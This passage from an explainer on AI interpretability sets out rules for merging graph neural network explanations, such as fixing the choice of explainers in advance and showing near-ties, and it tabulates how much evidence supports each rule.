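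Finally, the provider should fix the explainers, settings, random seeds, reference cases and tie-breaking rules before seeing any explanations. *Clash of the Explainers* (2023) describes a system that could help. Each explainer has written arguments for when to use it, such as that it is stable or needs little computation, and further rules settle conflicts between the arguments. Customers and auditors can read the arguments and rules to see the designer's assumptions. The provider would still have to publish them in advance, because otherwise someone could write them to justify a choice already made. Goethals and colleagues want regulators to require disclosure of the method and settings, and independent auditors to check them.

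The evidence for these rules is uneven:

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| State the question beside each answer | Reasoned from examples |
| Keep scales apart | Reasoned from the three-edge calculation; Habibi and colleagues use separate visual cues but have not yet evaluated their design with users |
| Show disagreement and near-ties | Partly tested: a version of Rieger and Hansen's average that gives less weight to areas of disagreement scored up to 0.5 points higher, but they did not test whether readers benefit from seeing the disagreement |
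| Check merged explanations on the model | Tested as a way to measure quality, on images and malware graphs |
| Report how well a student matches the GNN | Reasoned from the way student models work |
| Fix the choice of explainers in advance | Hinns and colleagues' experiments show that later detection often fails, but they do not test this rule |

Researchers could test the rules about scales and ties with a simple experiment. They could show two groups the same three edges, giving one group the merged scores and the other the original scores with a note about the near-tie. Both groups would then say which edges they expect to matter and how sure they are. If the note works, the second group should be less confident that the first edge matters more than the third.
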